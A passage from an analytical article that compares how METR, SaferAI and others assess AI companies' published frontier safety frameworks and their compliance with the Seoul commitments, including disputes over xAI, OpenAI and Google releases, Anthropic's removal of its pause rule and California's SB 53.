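METR found these elements in the 2024 policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then looked for them in the newer documents, so those three companies were almost certain to get nine out of nine. METR doesn't add the elements up itself. The totals in the table are only a rough guide, because they give a rule for updating the document as much weight as a threshold.

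The weakest frameworks do have serious gaps, though. METR found no capability thresholds in Naver's or Cohere's framework. The commitments allow other kinds of threshold, so this isn't automatically a failure, but it makes a "partial" verdict easy to understand. xAI's draft had no conditions for halting deployment or development, and such conditions are the core of paragraph IV.

The verdicts on Meta and Amazon are harder to explain. Each company's framework lacks one element, yet the tracker marked Amazon "fulfilled" and Meta "partial". Amazon's has no condition for halting development. The company promises not to deploy a model whose risks it can't mitigate, but in paragraph IV it had agreed not to develop such a model either. Meta does promise to stop development in that case. METR couldn't find a timetable for evaluations in Meta's framework, but the commitments don't ask for one.

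On these two points, Meta's framework is closer than Amazon's to what the companies signed. The Midas Project may have marked Meta down for another reason, possibly that Meta's most serious threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A model no more dangerous than a rival's might not cross that threshold. In METR's December 2025 edition, Meta has all nine elements and Amazon still has eight.

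METR records whether an element is present, which is a low bar. Google gets credit for both halting conditions because it says its response to a dangerous model "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold. xAI's draft gets credit for thresholds written as "X%" followed by an example figure. METR also didn't measure whether companies followed their frameworks. A company could therefore score nine out of nine with a weak framework, or with one it ignores.

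### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI tried to measure how much detail and commitment each framework contains. It took its criteria from older high-risk industries and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. It scored twelve companies on each criterion from 0% to 100%, and marked down phrases such as "we may consider". It published a quotation and its reasoning for every score, so its results are much easier to check than the tracker's grades.

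The overall scores run from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A young industry would be expected to fall well short of SaferAI's standard, which SaferAI itself calls "aspirational". The more telling figure is 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve already has on each criterion. Naver, for example, promises to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold, while most of the companies commit to no regular schedule. Amazon describes its security in enough detail to name its encryption standards.

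So companies could write much better frameworks without inventing anything new, though this doesn't show that all of them could do what those frameworks promised. SaferAI notes that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to act on them.

The ranking fits the tracker's verdicts except for Meta, which scores above Google, Microsoft and Amazon. For having a clear policy to halt development, Meta gets 50%, the highest score any company achieved, and Amazon gets 25% or less. METR found the same weakness in Amazon's framework, and these two separate assessments make it hard to defend the tracker's ordering of Meta and Amazon.

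It is less clear whether Meta also belongs above Google. SaferAI acknowledges that AI Lab Watch, another project that scores AI companies, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. But AI Lab Watch also counts things outside the frameworks, such as published research. The Future of Life Institute grades the frameworks separately from companies' other practices, and in July 2026 it gave Google a C and Meta a C-.

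All these comparisons call for some caution. SaferAI scored newer versions of the frameworks than the tracker did for at least Anthropic, Google and xAI. It also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The paper discloses this, but G42's 24% is not an independent result, especially since the criteria come from earlier work by SaferAI's staff. This conflict of interest doesn't affect the comparison between Meta and Amazon.

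SaferAI also describes all twelve companies as having "fulfilled their commitments to publish safety frameworks", but it means only that each has published a framework, not that the framework contains everything the tracker checked for.

### Were the thresholds really vague?

The Midas Project complained that the thresholds at all the companies were vague, but it gave no example. In the excerpts of Microsoft's framework that METR reproduces, for instance, a model counts as high-risk if it gives an expert "a meaningful uplift" in developing a new chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Two careful testers could disagree about whether the same results showed meaningful uplift. Microsoft says it chose qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while the science is still young. That is a fair reason, but such thresholds leave outsiders with little to check.

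SaferAI found the same vagueness at nearly every company, which strongly supports the tracker's complaint. It uses "meaningful uplift" as its own example of a vague threshold, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their thresholds. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get past them. SaferAI concludes that this vagueness makes it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

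However, the complaint was slightly too broad. Google's framework of 4 February 2025 had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. Google's next version dropped the figure and referred only to "historical rates". OpenAI became more specific, and one of its newer thresholds is a model that produces a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

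### Did the companies follow their frameworks?

In paragraph VI, the signatories also promised to keep to what they had agreed, but neither METR's table nor SaferAI's scores can show whether they did. Much of the evidence on this comes from Gallagher's article for The Midas Project's newsletter. The article therefore isn't an independent check on the tracker, but it does report the companies' replies.

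xAI is the plainest case. A week after publishing its final framework, it released a coding model that broke the framework's 50% limit on the MASK honesty test, and argued that the limit didn't apply. Gallagher adds that xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score just inside the limit, at 49%. The limit may therefore have had some influence on a general-purpose model, or the result may be a coincidence.

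xAI had also loosened other parts of the framework before it was final. In the February draft, it committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases. SaferAI found that the August version had dropped the first commitment and changed the second to "may notify". By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute could find no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, and called the thresholds effectively non-binding.

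SaferAI also cites xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 without the test results it had promised to publish. This example is less convincing because only the draft framework existed at the time, and it excluded models already in development.

Companies with better verdicts have also faced disputes over their frameworks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it meant those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods. It says it has no robust way to test for that ability.

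Google upgraded the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 the same month, and the new version more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on a reasoning test. Google has promised to run new evaluations when performance increases materially. A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied, then said that Google had run additional ones. Each company was interpreting its own rule after building the model, and nobody outside could overrule it, though both may have been acting in good faith.

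### Anthropic's revision

Anthropic removed its rule on pausing, rather than breaking it, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026. The company's chief scientist blamed competition, but Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. According to Gallagher, he said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding one could force a ruinous slowdown. He didn't believe the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

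Karnofsky's argument applies to every framework built on paragraph IV. A company that measures its own models and must stop if the result is bad has a strong reason to find a good result. Dropping the obligation to stop removes that incentive. Letting an outsider do the measuring would reduce the incentive while keeping the obligation.

How far the revision breaks the Seoul commitments is debatable. Signatories may change their approach if they say so publicly and give reasons, and Anthropic did. SaferAI praises the "extensive public reasoning" behind the change and contrasts it with revisions that xAI and Google made without clear justification. But the promise in paragraph IV has no exception for competitors' actions, and a company that no longer promises to pause on its own has given up a substantial part of that promise.

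The earlier policy was also less absolute than its reputation, because it already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection.

### A wider retreat

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approached a red line, in some cases by making the pledge depend on competitors. The seven outside experts who graded the companies for the institute wrote that the shifting commitments had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The tracker had marked three of the four companies "fulfilled".

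According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern. That is a reason to be careful with the grades, which depend on the reviewers' judgement. It matters less for the finding about pauses, since anyone can check it by comparing the old and new frameworks. SaferAI compared Google's and found that the latest version lets the company justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds relative to competitors' models.

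The closest the leading companies have come to a collective reply is their support for a coordinated pause. The institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All of this support is conditional on other leading developers, including those in China, stopping at the same time. That position is coherent, and perhaps a better policy than stopping alone, but it differs from what they signed in Seoul, where each company made its promise individually.

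Mistral AI, which came last in the index and has no framework, did respond. It told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of such models is a check on a few powerful companies. This doesn't explain why Mistral has no framework. A developer can't take back a model once it has released the weights, so a written rule about when to withhold a model is, if anything, more useful for an open developer.

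### From promise to law

California has since made part of the promise a legal duty. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, although SaferAI notes that what would count as a violation is legally unclear.

Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes that document as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy at the time, with risk tiers but no binding measures for them.
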